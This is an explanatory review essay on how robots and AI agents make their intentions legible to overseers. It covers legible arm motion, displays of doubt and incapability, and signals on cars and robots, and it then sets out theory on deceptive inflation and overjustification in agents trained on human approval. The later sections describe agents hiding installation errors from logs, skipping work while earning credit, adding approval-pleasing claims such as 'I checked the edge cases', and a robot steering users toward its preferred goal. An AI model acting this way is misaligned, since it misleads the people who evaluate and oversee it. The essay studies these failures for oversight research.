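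Here $\theta^*$ is the goal the robot considers most likely, and $\pi(a \mid \theta)$ is how likely a user who wanted $\theta$ would be to make the movement $a$. Suppose the robot thinks the user wants a tissue. If someone who wanted the tissue would be four times as likely to make the movement as someone who wanted the cup, the measure is log 4, or about 1.4. Zero means the movement fits both objects equally well, and a negative value means it fits the cup better. When there are several alternatives, the measure uses only the one most easily confused with $\theta^*$.

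The robot uses the same $\pi$ to interpret the user's joystick inputs, so it assumes she will read its movements as if another person were steering.

At each step the robot picks the movement that maximises

$$\lambda\,\mathcal{L}(a) + Q(a)$$

where $Q(a)$ is higher the closer the step brings the hand to the inferred goal. With $\lambda$ at zero this is ordinary assistance along the shortest path. The robot considers only directions within a cone around the direct line, which keeps it from swinging out without limit, much as the cap on path cost does for a planned path. Since $\mathcal{L}$ has no units and $Q$ is a distance, a weight that works on a screen measured in pixels can't simply be transferred to a real arm.

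In a simulation, 20 people used a game controller to steer a dot towards one of two targets that lay close together on the far side of a screen. Each person did five trials at each of three weights. Halfway through a trial, the system paused and asked whether the robot had understood their intention and which target it had inferred.

| | Ordinary assistance ($\lambda = 0$) | Medium ($\lambda = 5$) | High ($\lambda = 10$) |
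|---|---|---|---|
| Felt that the robot understood them | 38% | 96% | 99% |
| Correctly named the inferred target | 54% | 96% | 99% |
| Intuitiveness (out of 10) | 3.9 | 6.7 | 8.4 |
| Quality of collaboration (out of 10) | 4.3 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

Guessing between two targets would be right 50% of the time, so ordinary assistance revealed almost nothing about the inference by the halfway point. The medium weight provided nearly all of the benefit. Both legible settings also reduced how hard people pushed the stick. The high weight made the motion even more intuitive but did not improve collaboration further, and some people found it too assertive and preferred the medium setting.

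Liu and colleagues then had 15 people steer a real six-jointed arm to one of two small boxes 8 cm apart. Legible assistance raised the average rating for intuitiveness from 5.1 to 8.3 and for collaboration from 5.3 to 8.2. User effort fell by 27%, but the average reach took 12% longer (11.1 seconds instead of 9.9).

Liu and colleagues take the drop in effort as a sign that people recognised a correct inference and let the robot continue. That is plausible, but they didn't test it directly. Stopping a moving arm to ask questions would have been a safety risk, so they didn't ask anyone in this study to name the goal the robot had inferred. People may also push less because an arm that moves decisively is harder to oppose, which would produce the same measurements.

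### Showing doubt and inability

An overseer also needs to know when an agent is unsure. In *Anatomy of Uncertainty*, Bector, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) point out that a robot can look more certain than it is if it moves the same way whatever it has perceived. They designed four ways for a robot arm to approach an object. The confident arm moves straight in with one pause, the curious one looks from side to side, the hesitant one keeps stopping and drawing back, and the fearful one recoils and shivers.

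Fifty-five people watched animations of the confident, fearful, hesitant and curious arms and chose a description for each from a list. Forty-seven chose the intended description for the confident arm, 38 for the fearful one, 34 for the hesitant one and 29 for the curious one. Thirteen people mistook curiosity for hesitation, and 14 mistook hesitation for fear. Confidence was easier to convey than any of the three kinds of doubt. Almost everyone also thought the arm looked more confident when it approached faster or paused for less time. Bector and colleagues set these movements by hand, so an arm could look just as confident without any basis for it.

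An agent also has to convey its doubt when the overseer isn't looking. Liu and colleagues assume that the user is watching the arm, but people often look away once it seems to be doing well. Mullen and colleagues had ten people teach an arm while playing a game on a screen that faced another way. A headset that overlaid the robot's likely paths on the room, with likelier paths in brighter orange, didn't reduce the time people spent teaching compared with a display on the game screen, but combining the headset with a wristband did. The wristband squeezed and vibrated when the arm reached a point where its likely goals called for different movements, such as up to one shelf or down to another. Before that point, the robot's doubt didn't affect what it should do, so it had no reason to interrupt anyone.

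A robot may also know what it should do and be unable to do it. If it grips a cup that is too heavy to lift and just stops, an observer may not know what it was trying to do, or may think it has crashed. In *Expressing Robot Incapability*, Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018) had the robot keep its hand still and use the rest of its body to imitate the movement the hand would have made. The elbow rises when the cup is too heavy, and the elbow, shoulder and base press forward when a shelf won't move. The robot searches for a movement of these parts that is large enough to notice and points in the direction the hand should have gone. A more obvious method, in which the joints move towards the positions they would have after a successful lift, sent the elbow down.

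When a robot attempts a task it already knows it will fail, the attempt serves only to inform people. In preliminary studies with 60 people each, Kwon and colleagues found that people preferred a fast attempt followed by a slower return, and three attempts to one. In the main study, 120 people watched a simulated robot fail at one of five tasks. Half of them saw it make these attempts, and the other half saw it repeatedly back off and return to the point of failure. When asked to rank four possible goals, 95% of those who saw the attempts put the correct one first, compared with 60% of the others. The benefit was largest for pushing tasks and smaller for lifting tasks, because a hand around a cup already suggests lifting.

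The reason for the failure was harder to convey. Out of five explanations, the correct one rose from third place on average to second. People also rated the expressive robot as more trustworthy and a better teammate, although it had failed at the same tasks. That may be fair, since it showed its limits more clearly. But the study didn't test whether people could predict what else the robot would be unable to do, which an overseer would want from the display. The method also covers only cases where the hand can't move any further, not a failed grasp or an object the robot can't see.

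### When the agent is confident and wrong

A robot can show doubt or inability only if it has noticed the problem. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test a robot that is highly confident about the wrong goal. They suspect that clear, forceful help from such a robot would make the mistake more conspicuous and harder for the user to ignore.

Such confidence can arise from ordinary use. Suppose the user wants a pen that lies beyond the tissue, but the robot considers only the tissue and the cup as possible goals. If the robot starts out thinking both equally likely, and each push of the joystick is twice as likely from someone who wants the tissue as from someone who wants the cup, then after four pushes it gives the tissue a probability of 94%.

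An early experiment suggests that users in this position need a clearer display. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks*, had eight students steer the robot HERB by moving their own arms, with the goal of grasping the farther of two objects. In some trials the robot helped them towards the nearer, wrong one. A timid version never took control away from the user, and an aggressive version took over once its confidence passed a threshold. Tasks took about 30 seconds longer when the robot was wrong, and results were worst when it was also aggressive. Some users said that they no longer trusted the aggressive version after seeing the robot make a mistake, and that they couldn't tell from its motion whether it was right. HERB's motion wasn't designed to be legible, and an arm that made its target obvious would have warned them.

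The same experiment shows that a warning isn't enough if the user can't act on it. In Liu and colleagues' system, the robot's movements tend to become clearer and more forceful together. The user's share of control starts at 60% and can fall to 20% when the robot is certain and close to the goal it has inferred. The user and the robot had the same top speed in the simulation, so with a 20% share, a user pushing straight back at full speed would only slow the wrong movement to 60% of full speed. The robot also treats her push as evidence, and if its confidence drops below 60%, she gets her 60% share back and can slowly turn the arm around. Whether she can do this in time depends on how quickly the robot's confidence falls. If she lets go of the stick, the robot takes full control.

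People may also yield control to a robot that doesn't overpower them. In Brooks and Szafir's *Visualization of Intended Assistance for Acceptance of Shared Control* (2020), 27 people wearing headsets steered a robot arm to grasp objects on a table. They left the controls alone for 33% of the movement when they saw nothing of the robot's plans, 39% when a sphere marked the goal it had inferred, and 58% when they also saw its planned path. Yielding control is sensible when the robot is right. Brooks and Szafir suggest that seeing the robot's path may also change the path the user intends to take, but leave this question to future work. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017) describes a robot that uses this kind of influence deliberately. It estimates how likely a person is to switch goals in response to its actions and guides her towards a goal it rates as better, which does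 harm if the rating is wrong.

Studies of AI advice show that people are bad at detecting misplaced confidence. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. In one group, the AI displayed an average confidence of 80%, and only 26% of people noticed that this was too high. They followed wrong advice 41% of the time, against 28% in a group that saw accurate confidence figures. In a second experiment, the researchers told people about the miscalibration and gave them feedback on their answers. This time 74% noticed the overconfidence, but they also trusted the AI's correct advice less, and their results didn't improve significantly. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) found a similar tradeoff even when the AI expressed doubt honestly. People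 who saw its confidence relied less on its wrong answers but also made less use of its right ones.

These results don't transfer directly to the assistive arm, because the people looking at the photographs often didn't know the answer. Someone who wants the cup knows what she wants, so she can see the mistake at once when the arm veers towards the tissue. A person teaching a robot her own preferences about dishes can also spot its mistakes. But an observer usually can't check whether a cup is too heavy for a robot, so a mistaken display of inability would probably fool her. A clear display of a wrong belief should therefore help an overseer who can judge the belief for herself, but mislead one who depends on the agent for the answer.

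Even an overseer who can judge what the robot has learned needs enough control to act on that judgment. A designer could provide that control by making the robot arm's movements clear but not forceful. None of these studies varied clarity and force separately while the robot was wrong, so it is unknown how much this would help.

Some systems already give up control when the user seems to want something that isn't among their candidate goals. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a language model keeps proposing new goals as the scene changes, and the robot returns full control to the user if her movements fit none of them. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) describes a similar precaution, after which the robot can learn the missing task from a few demonstrations. In the pen example, such a robot could notice that the user's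 movements didn't fit the tissue or the cup well, and stop helping before it became confident about either.

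## The case for efficient action with separate signals

A robot that bends its path travels farther on every reach, and the observer learns only which of a few known objects the robot wants. The robot could instead do the task efficiently and use a separate signal for anything else the observer needs to know. The arm that clears the table could reach straight for the left cup and say "left cup" as it starts moving.

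Observers already expect efficient movement. *But where are you going*, a paper on robots that move among people, cites experiments in which people preferred robots that moved predictably and performed better when working near them.

Ordinary movement is also often clear enough. The observations in *To Walk or Not to Walk* (2017) suggest that pedestrians judge what a car will do from its movement more often than from eye contact or gestures. *Hello, is it me you're Stopping for?* (Lee, Sidorov and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 30 people in virtual reality. An approaching car braked either to let them cross or to join a queue at a red light ahead. In over 40% of trials, people crossed at once, while the car was still more than 39 metres away. When the car carried no signal, people crossed while it was between 39 and 6 metres away in 21% of trials where it was yielding and 11% of trials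 where it was braking for the light. The yielding car braked harder, and people could evidently tell, although nobody had designed the braking to be legible.

When a robot's movement leaves its reasons unclear, words can explain more than a curved path can. The robot with the protruding arm could say that its arm won't fit past the wall. Speaking also requires it to know less about its observer, because it only has to know that she understands the sentence and doesn't have to predict which path she considers efficient.

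Signals do have drawbacks. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues, 2017) points out that forming and understanding a message both take time and effort. *Defining an Evaluation Method for External Human-Machine Interfaces* (2026) cites research in which displays on cars shortened a crossing by about one second, and suggests that this may not be worth the cost of installing them.

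### Motion, light, text and sound compared

Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, compared four ways for Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot to signal its next action: body movement (leaning, bowing or moving its arm), a lamp, a phrase such as "TURNING LEFT" on a screen, and the same phrase spoken aloud. They filmed the robot turning, setting off, passing a pedestrian and meeting one at a crosswalk. Within each situation, its route stayed the same and only the signal changed. Each of 210 people watched ten short clips online and predicted the robot's next action from six options.

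Without a signal, people answered correctly about 14% of the time, no better than picking at random. Body movement raised this to 44%, lights to 58%, speech to 82% and text to 88%. Adding a second signal to lights, speech or text didn't improve accuracy. People were slightly less confident with body movement than with no signal (4.2 against 4.7 on a seven-point scale), although they were right three times as often. Trust didn't differ significantly between the types of signal.

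The gap overstates the advantage of words, because the phrases nearly repeated the answer options and the videos showed the screen enlarged. Cohen and colleagues accept that online videos may exaggerate how well explicit signals work, and they list noise, viewpoint and language differences as practical obstacles. They also designed the body movements by hand and never altered the robot's route, so the study doesn't compare text with a path optimised for legibility.

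In *Efficient and Trustworthy Social Navigation Via Explicit and Implicit Robot-Human Communication*, Che, Okamura and Sadigh (2018) had twelve people walk across a room while a real wheeled robot crossed their path. The participants had arithmetic questions to remember so that they wouldn't just watch the robot. In each crossing, the robot was meant either to let the person go first or to go first itself, and a small motor that the person wore signaled which with three short vibrations or one long one. Without the motor, the robot could only adjust its speed and direction, using a model of how the person would react. In the simplest version, it avoided collisions without predicting anything.

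| | Messages and motion | Motion only | Collision avoidance only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person passed in front when the robot meant to yield | 94% | 72% | 33% |
| Person passed in front when the robot meant to go first | 11% | 50% | 55% |
| Trust (out of 7) | 6.6 | 4.6 | 3.3 |

Motion alone worked fairly well when the robot meant to yield, because people could see it slow down early. When it meant to go first, people could learn almost nothing from its motion and needed the vibration to know its plan. However, the robot that sent messages also planned its motion around the person's reaction. Che and colleagues didn't test messages with plain efficient motion, so their result supports adding messages to motion planned around people more than it supports keeping the motion efficient and relying on messages to communicate.

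Their robot also had to decide when a message was worth sending. The planner subtracted a penalty for each message, and in simulation the robot sent them only when it was unclear who should go first. If the robot started very close to the crossing point, the person would let it pass anyway, and if it started far away, she would go first.

*Hey Robot, Which Way Are You Going?* (Hetherington, Croft and Van der Loos, 2021) compared two visual signals, arrows projected onto the floor and flashing lights, by showing 229 people online videos of a mobile robot. People found the robot least acceptable when it gave no signal, and they usually preferred the arrows to the lights. The lights worked only for turns, where people already know what a car's turn signal means. Sunlight can wash out projected arrows, and objects can block them. The study measured how acceptable people found the robot, not how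 often they guessed its movement correctly, so it doesn't show whether arrows would help people predict movement as accurately as text does.

### Choosing what to say

A robot that talks could read out its whole plan from the first step. This is slow, because plans for different goals often begin alike. In *The Mirror Agent Model*, Persiani and Hellström instead score each possible statement by how much it would raise the probability that the observer gives to the robot's actual plan:

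$$\text{gain}(o) = \log P(o \mid \pi_R) - \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[P(o \mid \pi)\big]$$

Here $o$ is the statement and $\pi_R$ is the robot's plan. The second term averages over all plans the observer considers possible. A statement scores highly if it fits the robot's plan and few of the others.

Suppose a warehouse worker considers four plans equally likely, and a robot following any of them would be equally likely to mention each action in it. "I will go to the corridor" fits all four plans, so the probability of the true plan stays at 25%. "I will grab a red circle" fits two, which raises it to 50%, and "I will leave by the bottom door" fits only one, which raises it to 100%. If the robot announced an action that wasn't in its plan, the probability of the true plan would fall to zero, so the rule never selects a false statement as long as the robot aims to be understood correctly.

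Persiani and Hellström (2025), in *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, tested the rule on ten people. In each of 12 scenarios, a robot in a warehouse planned to pick up two objects and leave by one of three doors, stopping to recharge in half of the scenarios. The participants saw a map and read the robot's planned actions one at a time. After each action, they chose among three possible goals or said they didn't know. The actions came in plan order, in reverse, or with the most informative first.

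With the informative order, people were right 85% of the time after reading a fifth of the plan, or about two actions. To do as well, they needed half of the plan in reverse order and nearly all of it in plan order. The most informative actions were those that directly achieved the goal, such as picking up the objects and leaving by a particular door, followed by those that best revealed what the robot believed. Persiani and Hellström explain that the last actions of a plan require the most commitment, since it would be irrational to complete one goal and then pursue a different one. A robot can't perform its last step first, but it can report that step in a sentence before it moves.

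Ten people is a small sample, and the advantage over reverse order was much less certain than that over plan order. In computer tests on standard planning problems, reverse order was equally informative for the first tenth of the plan. A designer could therefore get much of the benefit by having the robot state its goal first.

The rule also depends on people believing what the robot tells them. Nikolaidis and colleagues asked 151 people online to help the robot HERB carry a table out of a room. The robot needed to face the door so its sensors could detect the exit, but the experimenters had nudged people towards turning the table the other way. When HERB could only push back, 60% of people eventually gave in. When it could also say "I think I know the best way of doing the task", 79% did, not a significant improvement. When it could instead say "Let's rotate the table clockwise", everyone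 did.

Several people doubted that HERB knew best, and dropping the words "I think" didn't help significantly. Nikolaidis and colleagues contrast this with an earlier driving study in which messages such as "There is an obstacle ahead" improved performance. Unlike a driver, who can look for the obstacle, HERB's partners had no way to check its claim. The command worked best even though it gave no reason for turning the table, so we can't judge how informative a message is by how many people comply with it.

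### Learning the signal and dividing attention

People can understand a straight reach without explanation, but they have to learn what a new light means. Lee and colleagues gave some cars flashing headlights, which British drivers commonly use to give way, and others a slowly pulsing band of light, without explaining either signal. When the car was yielding, people stepped out while it was between 39 and 6 metres away in 34% of trials with the headlights and 21% with the light band, the same as with no signal.

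People can also find meaning in details that designers might consider decoration. In *A Study on the Effects of the Dynamic Features of Light-Based eHMI*, people decided whether to cross in front of a slowing car that had a light display on its exterior (an external human-machine interface, or eHMI). They refused in 93 of 640 trials when the light's animation ran fast, and in 44 of 640 when it ran slowly.

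A signal that people understand can help. *Effect of vehicle external acceleration signal light on pedestrian-vehicle interaction* (Li, Pan and Xiang, 2023) found that, on a test track and in videos, a light signalling acceleration helped pedestrians understand a car's intention sooner and make safer crossing decisions.

But real streets often have several cars, and pedestrians must divide their attention between each display and the rest of the traffic. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, had 45 people cross a virtual multi-lane street while a headset tracked their eyes. They measured how narrowly a car missed each person by the time between the person leaving a spot and the car reaching it. In the first lane, this margin averaged 2.6 seconds when no car had a display, between 1.7 and 2.0 seconds when cars in one lane had displays, and between 1.2 and 1.9 seconds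 when cars in both lanes did.

Distraction can weaken legible motion too, as Goyal and colleagues point out, but a vibration can reach someone who is looking elsewhere.

### What people did when the display was wrong

In *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020) studied what pedestrians do when a car signals that it is yielding but doesn't stop. Sixty people took part in a simulator large enough to walk around in, where an automated car repeatedly approached a crossing. They knew that a lit band around the car meant it was yielding. The car yielded the first 18 times the band lit up, but the next time it drove on at 48 km/h.

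Kaleefathullah and colleagues analysed the results of 53 people, having excluded seven others who often walked in front of cars that didn't stop. Of the 53, 19 were on the road when the car passed with its band lit. Those who stepped out had started walking as soon as the band lit up, and realised too late that the car wasn't slowing. In earlier trials where the car drove on with its band dark, hardly anyone had been on the road. Nobody could be hurt in the simulator, which may have made people bolder, but that doesn't easily explain why so many more were on the road when the band was lit.

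The mistake made people more careful, though not equally. The band normally lit up one second before the car began to brake for half of them, and one second after for the rest. Kaleefathullah and colleagues expected the early signal to make people rely on the band more. But when the band failed a second time, nobody in the early group was on the road, compared with five of the 25 in the late group. People in the early group may have had time to check whether the car was really slowing and still benefit from the signal, while the late signal left little time for both.

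Average trust fell to about 2 out of 10 after each failure, but after the first it largely recovered as soon as the band worked again. In *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians' Trust*, Hensch, Kreißig and colleagues (2022) also found that trust and acceptance fell after malfunctions, among 36 people who watched videos of a car in a parking area. People aged 65 or over rated the display more favourably than younger people throughout, which is a concern because they are more likely to be severely injured in an accident.

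Even a working display can mislead. In Lee and colleagues' study, both signals came on whenever the car began to brake, even for the red light. The red-light trials produced 14 collisions, 11 of them when the car used the familiar flashing headlights. After some experience, people became more cautious and went back to judging the car's movement. In Ye and colleagues' study, a display on cars in only one lane could mislead people about the cars in the other. "Walk" misled 42% or 53% of people, depending on which lane had it, while "Braking" misled 16% or 11%. Expertise evidently didn't protect the participants, more than three quarters of whom were transportation researchers or practitioners.

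A car display that reads "Walk" makes a claim about the whole street that one car can't support. "Braking" is safer because it describes only the car, but people looked at displays of this kind for longer and reported a higher mental load.

### Is a costly action harder to fake?

Someone who favours communicating through action can reply that these failures show the problem with messages that are easy to send. A car loses almost nothing by lighting a lamp, whether or not it is going to stop. But braking delays it, so a car that isn't going to yield has a reason not to brake.

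But a costly action is trustworthy only if it costs more for an agent that is faking than for one that is sincere. The formula for legible motion measures this difference. In the worked example with two cups, a bend in the arm's path makes the observer 88% sure that it is reaching for the right-hand cup. That bend costs 1.97 units more if the arm then turns back to the left-hand cup than if it continues to the right-hand one, while saying "right cup" costs the same in both cases.

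This protection is limited. Making her 95% sure instead of 88% raises the difference only to about 3 units, which an agent with enough to gain would accept. A less convincing feint takes even less effort. An arm could follow the straight line to the right-hand cup halfway and then switch to the left-hand one. This would add only 0.73 units, exactly as much as the honest bend, and she would be 68% sure of the wrong cup when the arm turned. The calculation also assumes that effort matters as much to the agent as the observer thinks. Many software agents can take extra steps with very little effort, so an elaborate detour by one of them may be hardly better evidence than a sentence in a report.

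Braking is better evidence than an exaggerated reach because a car that has stopped for a pedestrian has already done what she needed to know it would do, not because braking takes more effort. Similarly, *Design and evaluation of nonverbal motion cues for human-robot spatial interaction*, Hetherington's thesis, compared ways for a robot to yield at a doorway, and people found it most acceptable when the robot backed away rather than slowing down or rotating. A robot that has backed away has given up the doorway for the moment. The arm's wide swing doesn't commit it in this way, because the arm can still turn back.

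People who wait for the action get their information late. When the car in Lee and colleagues' study yielded without a signal, 35% of crossings began only once it had stopped or nearly stopped. With flashing headlights, this fell to 25%. Designers could make an early signal more reliable by tying it to the action, as a brake light is tied to the brake pedal. The collisions in the study show that this isn't enough if people read more into the signal than the action supports, so the signal should also indicate only that the car is braking.

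Observers can also check a message that takes little effort to send against what happens next. Che and colleagues simulated a robot that announced it would go first and then slowed down to yield. In their model, the person initially believed the message and changed her mind as she watched the robot slow. Checking helps only if the evidence arrives before the observer acts on the message, and it came too late for the people who stepped in front of Kaleefathullah's car.

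How much this matters depends on what the agent gains by being believed. The arm that clears a table gains nothing by misleading its partner, so its low-effort messages are as sincere as its more effortful movements, and the main danger is that it makes a mistake. When an agent does benefit from a false impression, an action that takes extra effort is good evidence of its intentions only if the agent would lose more by faking the action than it would gain.

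## The case against displays shaped by the observer's approval

In 2017, researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by having people judge videos of its attempts. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes how the hand was sometimes only in front of the ball, but the people watching believed it was grasping the ball and gave positive feedback. An agent that trains on an evaluator's approval finds its own display by trial and error, as the hand did without anyone designing it, whereas the designer of a legible robot decides what display would help an observer.

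The result can be *performative legibility*, a display shaped by how it looks to the observer rather than by what it truthfully and usefully tells her. Lang, Dragan and colleagues developed the main theory of how this happens.

### What the evaluator rewards

In their model, an agent's attempt at a task is a sequence of states, $s$, such as "Python installed, NumPy installed, finished". Its *true return*, $G(s)$, is how much the evaluator would value the attempt if she knew everything about it. She sees only an observation, $O(s)$, such as a log file, and different attempts can produce the same log. After reading the log, she gives each attempt $s'$ that might have produced it a probability $B(s' \mid O(s))$. The *apparent return* is the average value of those possibilities:

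$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s')$$

When the observer compares two attempts, she tends to pick the one with the higher apparent return, $G_{\text{obs}}$. The standard training method assumes that she saw everything, so it learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ and treats it as the true return, $G$. If two attempts produce the same log, they earn the same reward, however much they differ in value.

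Let $J(\pi)$ be the average true return of an agent following policy $\pi$, and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ its average apparent return. The training produces a high $J_{\text{obs}}$, although the user wants a high $J$.

### Overrating, underrating and the theorem

The evaluator can be wrong about an attempt in two directions. Lang and colleagues define the *overestimation error* and the *underestimation error* as

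$$E^+(s) = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)), \qquad E^-(s) = \max(0,\; G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s))$$

and write $\bar E^+(\pi)$ and $\bar E^-(\pi)$ for their averages over everything the agent does. They then compare the agent with a reference policy, which in the theorem is the truly best one, $\pi^*$:

- A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher average overestimation error than the reference and also a higher apparent return.
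- It shows *overjustification* if it has a lower average underestimation error than the reference and also a lower true return.

The reference policy matters because an agent could always have told people more. Scott Emmons, who also co-wrote the paper, gave an example in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (Filan, 2024). A robot that stands still leaves people knowing less about page 79 of the phone book than a robot that reads it aloud, but few people would call the first robot deceptive. Comparing an agent with the policy that does the job best avoids counting such silence as deception.

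According to the theorem, if the policy that looks best, $\pi_{\text{obs}}$, isn't truly best, and the truly best policy, $\pi^*$, doesn't look best, then $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This is because $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ has a higher apparent return and a lower true return than $\pi^*$, so its gap $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ is larger. This gap equals overestimation minus underestimation, $\bar E^+ - \bar E^-$, so $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ must have more overestimation, less underestimation or both. More overestimation counts as deceptive inflation because the apparent return is higher, and less underestimation counts as overjustification because the true return is lower.

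Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) restate the result as an inequality in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*. An inferior policy can look best only if the evaluator's error shifts in its favour by at least as much as its true return falls.

The theorem assumes that a given state always produces the same observation, that the evaluator makes unlimited comparisons, and that training finds the policy with the highest apparent return. It also assumes one evaluator with fixed values, whose mistakes in comparing attempts follow a known statistical pattern. Lang and colleagues consider this model of her mistakes optimistic and expect real training to have problems at least as bad. In the theorem's setting, the agent sees the whole environment and the evaluator doesn't know its policy. If she knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, her ratings would be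 right on average even if she observed nothing.

They also leave out agents that tell people directly how things went, such as an AI that manages a person's savings and assures that person the savings are growing. The theorem therefore applies more clearly to logs than to written reports.

### Logging for a sceptical evaluator

The paper's appendix shows when an agent switches to detailed logging. In its example, an agent that has installed Python can stop, install NumPy with default logging, or install it with detailed logging. Default logging records only errors. The installation succeeds half the time. Compared with stopping, a success is worth 5 and a failure −1, but a detailed log of a success burdens the reader, which subtracts 1 from the value of that success.

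If the log doesn't mention NumPy, call the probability that the evaluator gives to a quiet success her trust.

| What the agent does | True value | Apparent value at 10% trust | Apparent value at 90% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after Python | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Installs NumPy with default logging | 2.0 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Installs NumPy with detailed logging | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Default logging is actually the best option, but the agent never learns to use it, at any level of trust, because installing with it can never look better than stopping. If the installation succeeds, the log is the same as if the agent had stopped, and if it fails, the log shows an error.

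The apparent value of stopping is 5 times the evaluator's trust, while that of detailed logging is always 1.5, so the agent switches from logging to stopping when trust passes 30%. Below that level, the agent produces logs that the evaluator would rather not read. This is overjustification, and it loses a quarter of the achievable value. Above that level, the agent skips the installation but still gets credit for it. This is deceptive inflation, and it loses all of the achievable value.

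For a success probability $p$ and a reading cost $r$, the switch happens at

$$q = \frac{p(6-r) - 1}{5}$$

If the installation succeeded 90% of the time, the threshold would be 70%, so a reliable agent would log in detail even for a fairly trusting evaluator. Lang and colleagues also trained agents in simulation across a range of costs and levels of trust. The agents switched behavior where the formula predicted, except in four cases where they logged in detail instead of skipping the installation.

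Trust above the threshold is also self-defeating, because the agent responds by never installing NumPy, so the correct level of trust would have been zero. Emmons and Filan describe this as a problem of finding beliefs that match the agent those beliefs produce, but they don't analyse it.

The example also shows that the definition of overjustification is broader than its name suggests. At 90% trust, the agent that skips the NumPy installation meets the definition without informing anyone of anything. Skipping the installation removes the quiet successes that the evaluator would have slightly underrated, and it lowers the agent's true return. A fall in underestimation therefore doesn't prove that an agent tried to inform the evaluator.

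### Hiding an error

In the other main example, the agent has installed a graphics driver and can now install CUDA, a package that depends on it. It can do so openly, or with a setting that keeps errors out of the log. Relative to not trying, success is worth 10, an open failure −5 and a hidden failure −6. At a 50% chance of success, an open attempt is worth 2.5 on average and an attempt with hidden errors 2.0.

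If an attempt with hidden errors fails, the log doesn't mention CUDA, so the evaluator must guess whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. If she thinks these equally likely, she values the attempt with hidden errors at 3.5, and the agent learns to hide errors. This happens as long as she gives a hidden failure a probability below 5/6. Above that, the agent installs CUDA openly, which is actually the best policy.

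An open installation of CUDA records its successes without extra effort, so the agent can easily show good work. Enough scepticism from the observer therefore solves the problem here, though no amount solves it in the NumPy example.

Scepticism causes a different problem when the installation will probably fail. At a 10% chance of success, the agent should leave CUDA alone. But an evaluator who is 90% sure that a missing message means a hidden failure values leaving it alone at −5.4 and an open attempt at −3.5, which is the attempt's true value. So the agent makes an attempt that will probably fail, only to show that it isn't hiding a failure.

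### Wasteful, misleading and unconnected displays

These examples contain two kinds of performative legibility. In one, the display is truthful but wasteful, like the detailed log. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends her whole weekly hour with her advisor going through last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. Emmons gives Filan an example from childhood, in which he carries a broom through the living room on the way to every other room so his parents can see he is cleaning.

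A display can also mislead even if everything in it is true. The log of the hidden failure contains only a correct message about the driver, but the evaluator draws a false conclusion from the missing message.

The theorem covers both of these, but not a display that is unconnected to what the agent believes. Suppose a coding agent ends every report with "I checked the edge cases" because evaluators like to read it. When the code happens to handle the edge cases, the evaluator rates the work correctly. Both errors are zero, so the theory doesn't count this as a failure. But the agent would have written the sentence whatever it believed, so the sentence gives the evaluator no reason to be confident.

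This gap is partly deliberate. Emmons says the definitions avoid claims about what goes on inside the agent so that they apply to behaviour learned by trial and error. The agent in the model also sees everything, so the model can't represent an agent that hides that it is unsure or mistaken.

There is some evidence that training on approval also produces displays unconnected to what a model knows. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured how far the output of two language models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, shifted towards indifference to truth after training on human feedback. It concludes that such training systematically produces this indifference. Whether the visible reasoning of newer models reflects what they know is a separate question with its own evidence.

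### Isn't it good to be informed?

Filan objects that overjustification sounds welcome. Someone who worries that an AI is doing something wrong, or who has to design the next one, would want it to make an effort to keep her informed. Emmons mostly agrees. He describes overjustification as a tax on caution rather than a new danger. He also calls it a hopeful force, since the same training that rewards an agent for hiding its failures also rewards it for revealing its successes.

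The numbers in the NumPy example support him. The detailed log is worse than a quiet installation, but training on the evaluator's approval never produces a quiet installation. Her options are a detailed log, worth 1.5, or an agent that does nothing, worth 0. She should gladly accept the loss from the extra logging unless she can change how the agent is trained.

Filan also compares overjustification to costly signalling, the economists' term for proving a quality through a display that uses up resources. Emmons points out that the two differ in who bears the loss. The agent's reward is the evaluator's estimate, so the agent benefits from the display while the user loses real value. This weakens the argument that an action is trustworthy because it takes effort. An agent trained on approval has no reason to save its user's time unless the evaluator notices the waste.

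A further objection is that the examples understate how useful information is, because the evaluator in both only reads the log and rates the attempt. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies people who act on what they learn. In an assistance game, a person and an AI assistant share a goal, but only the person knows exactly what it is.

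In one of their examples, the assistant installs CUDA on a machine where logging is off, and succeeds half the time. The user then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running it is worth −0.5 on average, so she doesn't run it. If the assistant turns logging on, she runs it only when the installation has succeeded, for an average of 0.5. Here the assistant shares her goal, and it reveals errors because that helps her decide. The log would be worth having as long as producing and reading it reduced the average payoff by less than 0.5.

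### When a helpful assistant hides something

Emmons and colleagues show that helpful agents don't always reveal as much as they could, so an overseer can't treat every concealment as a warning. They call an action *observation-interfering* if another action available to the assistant would have had the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward, but given the person strictly more information.

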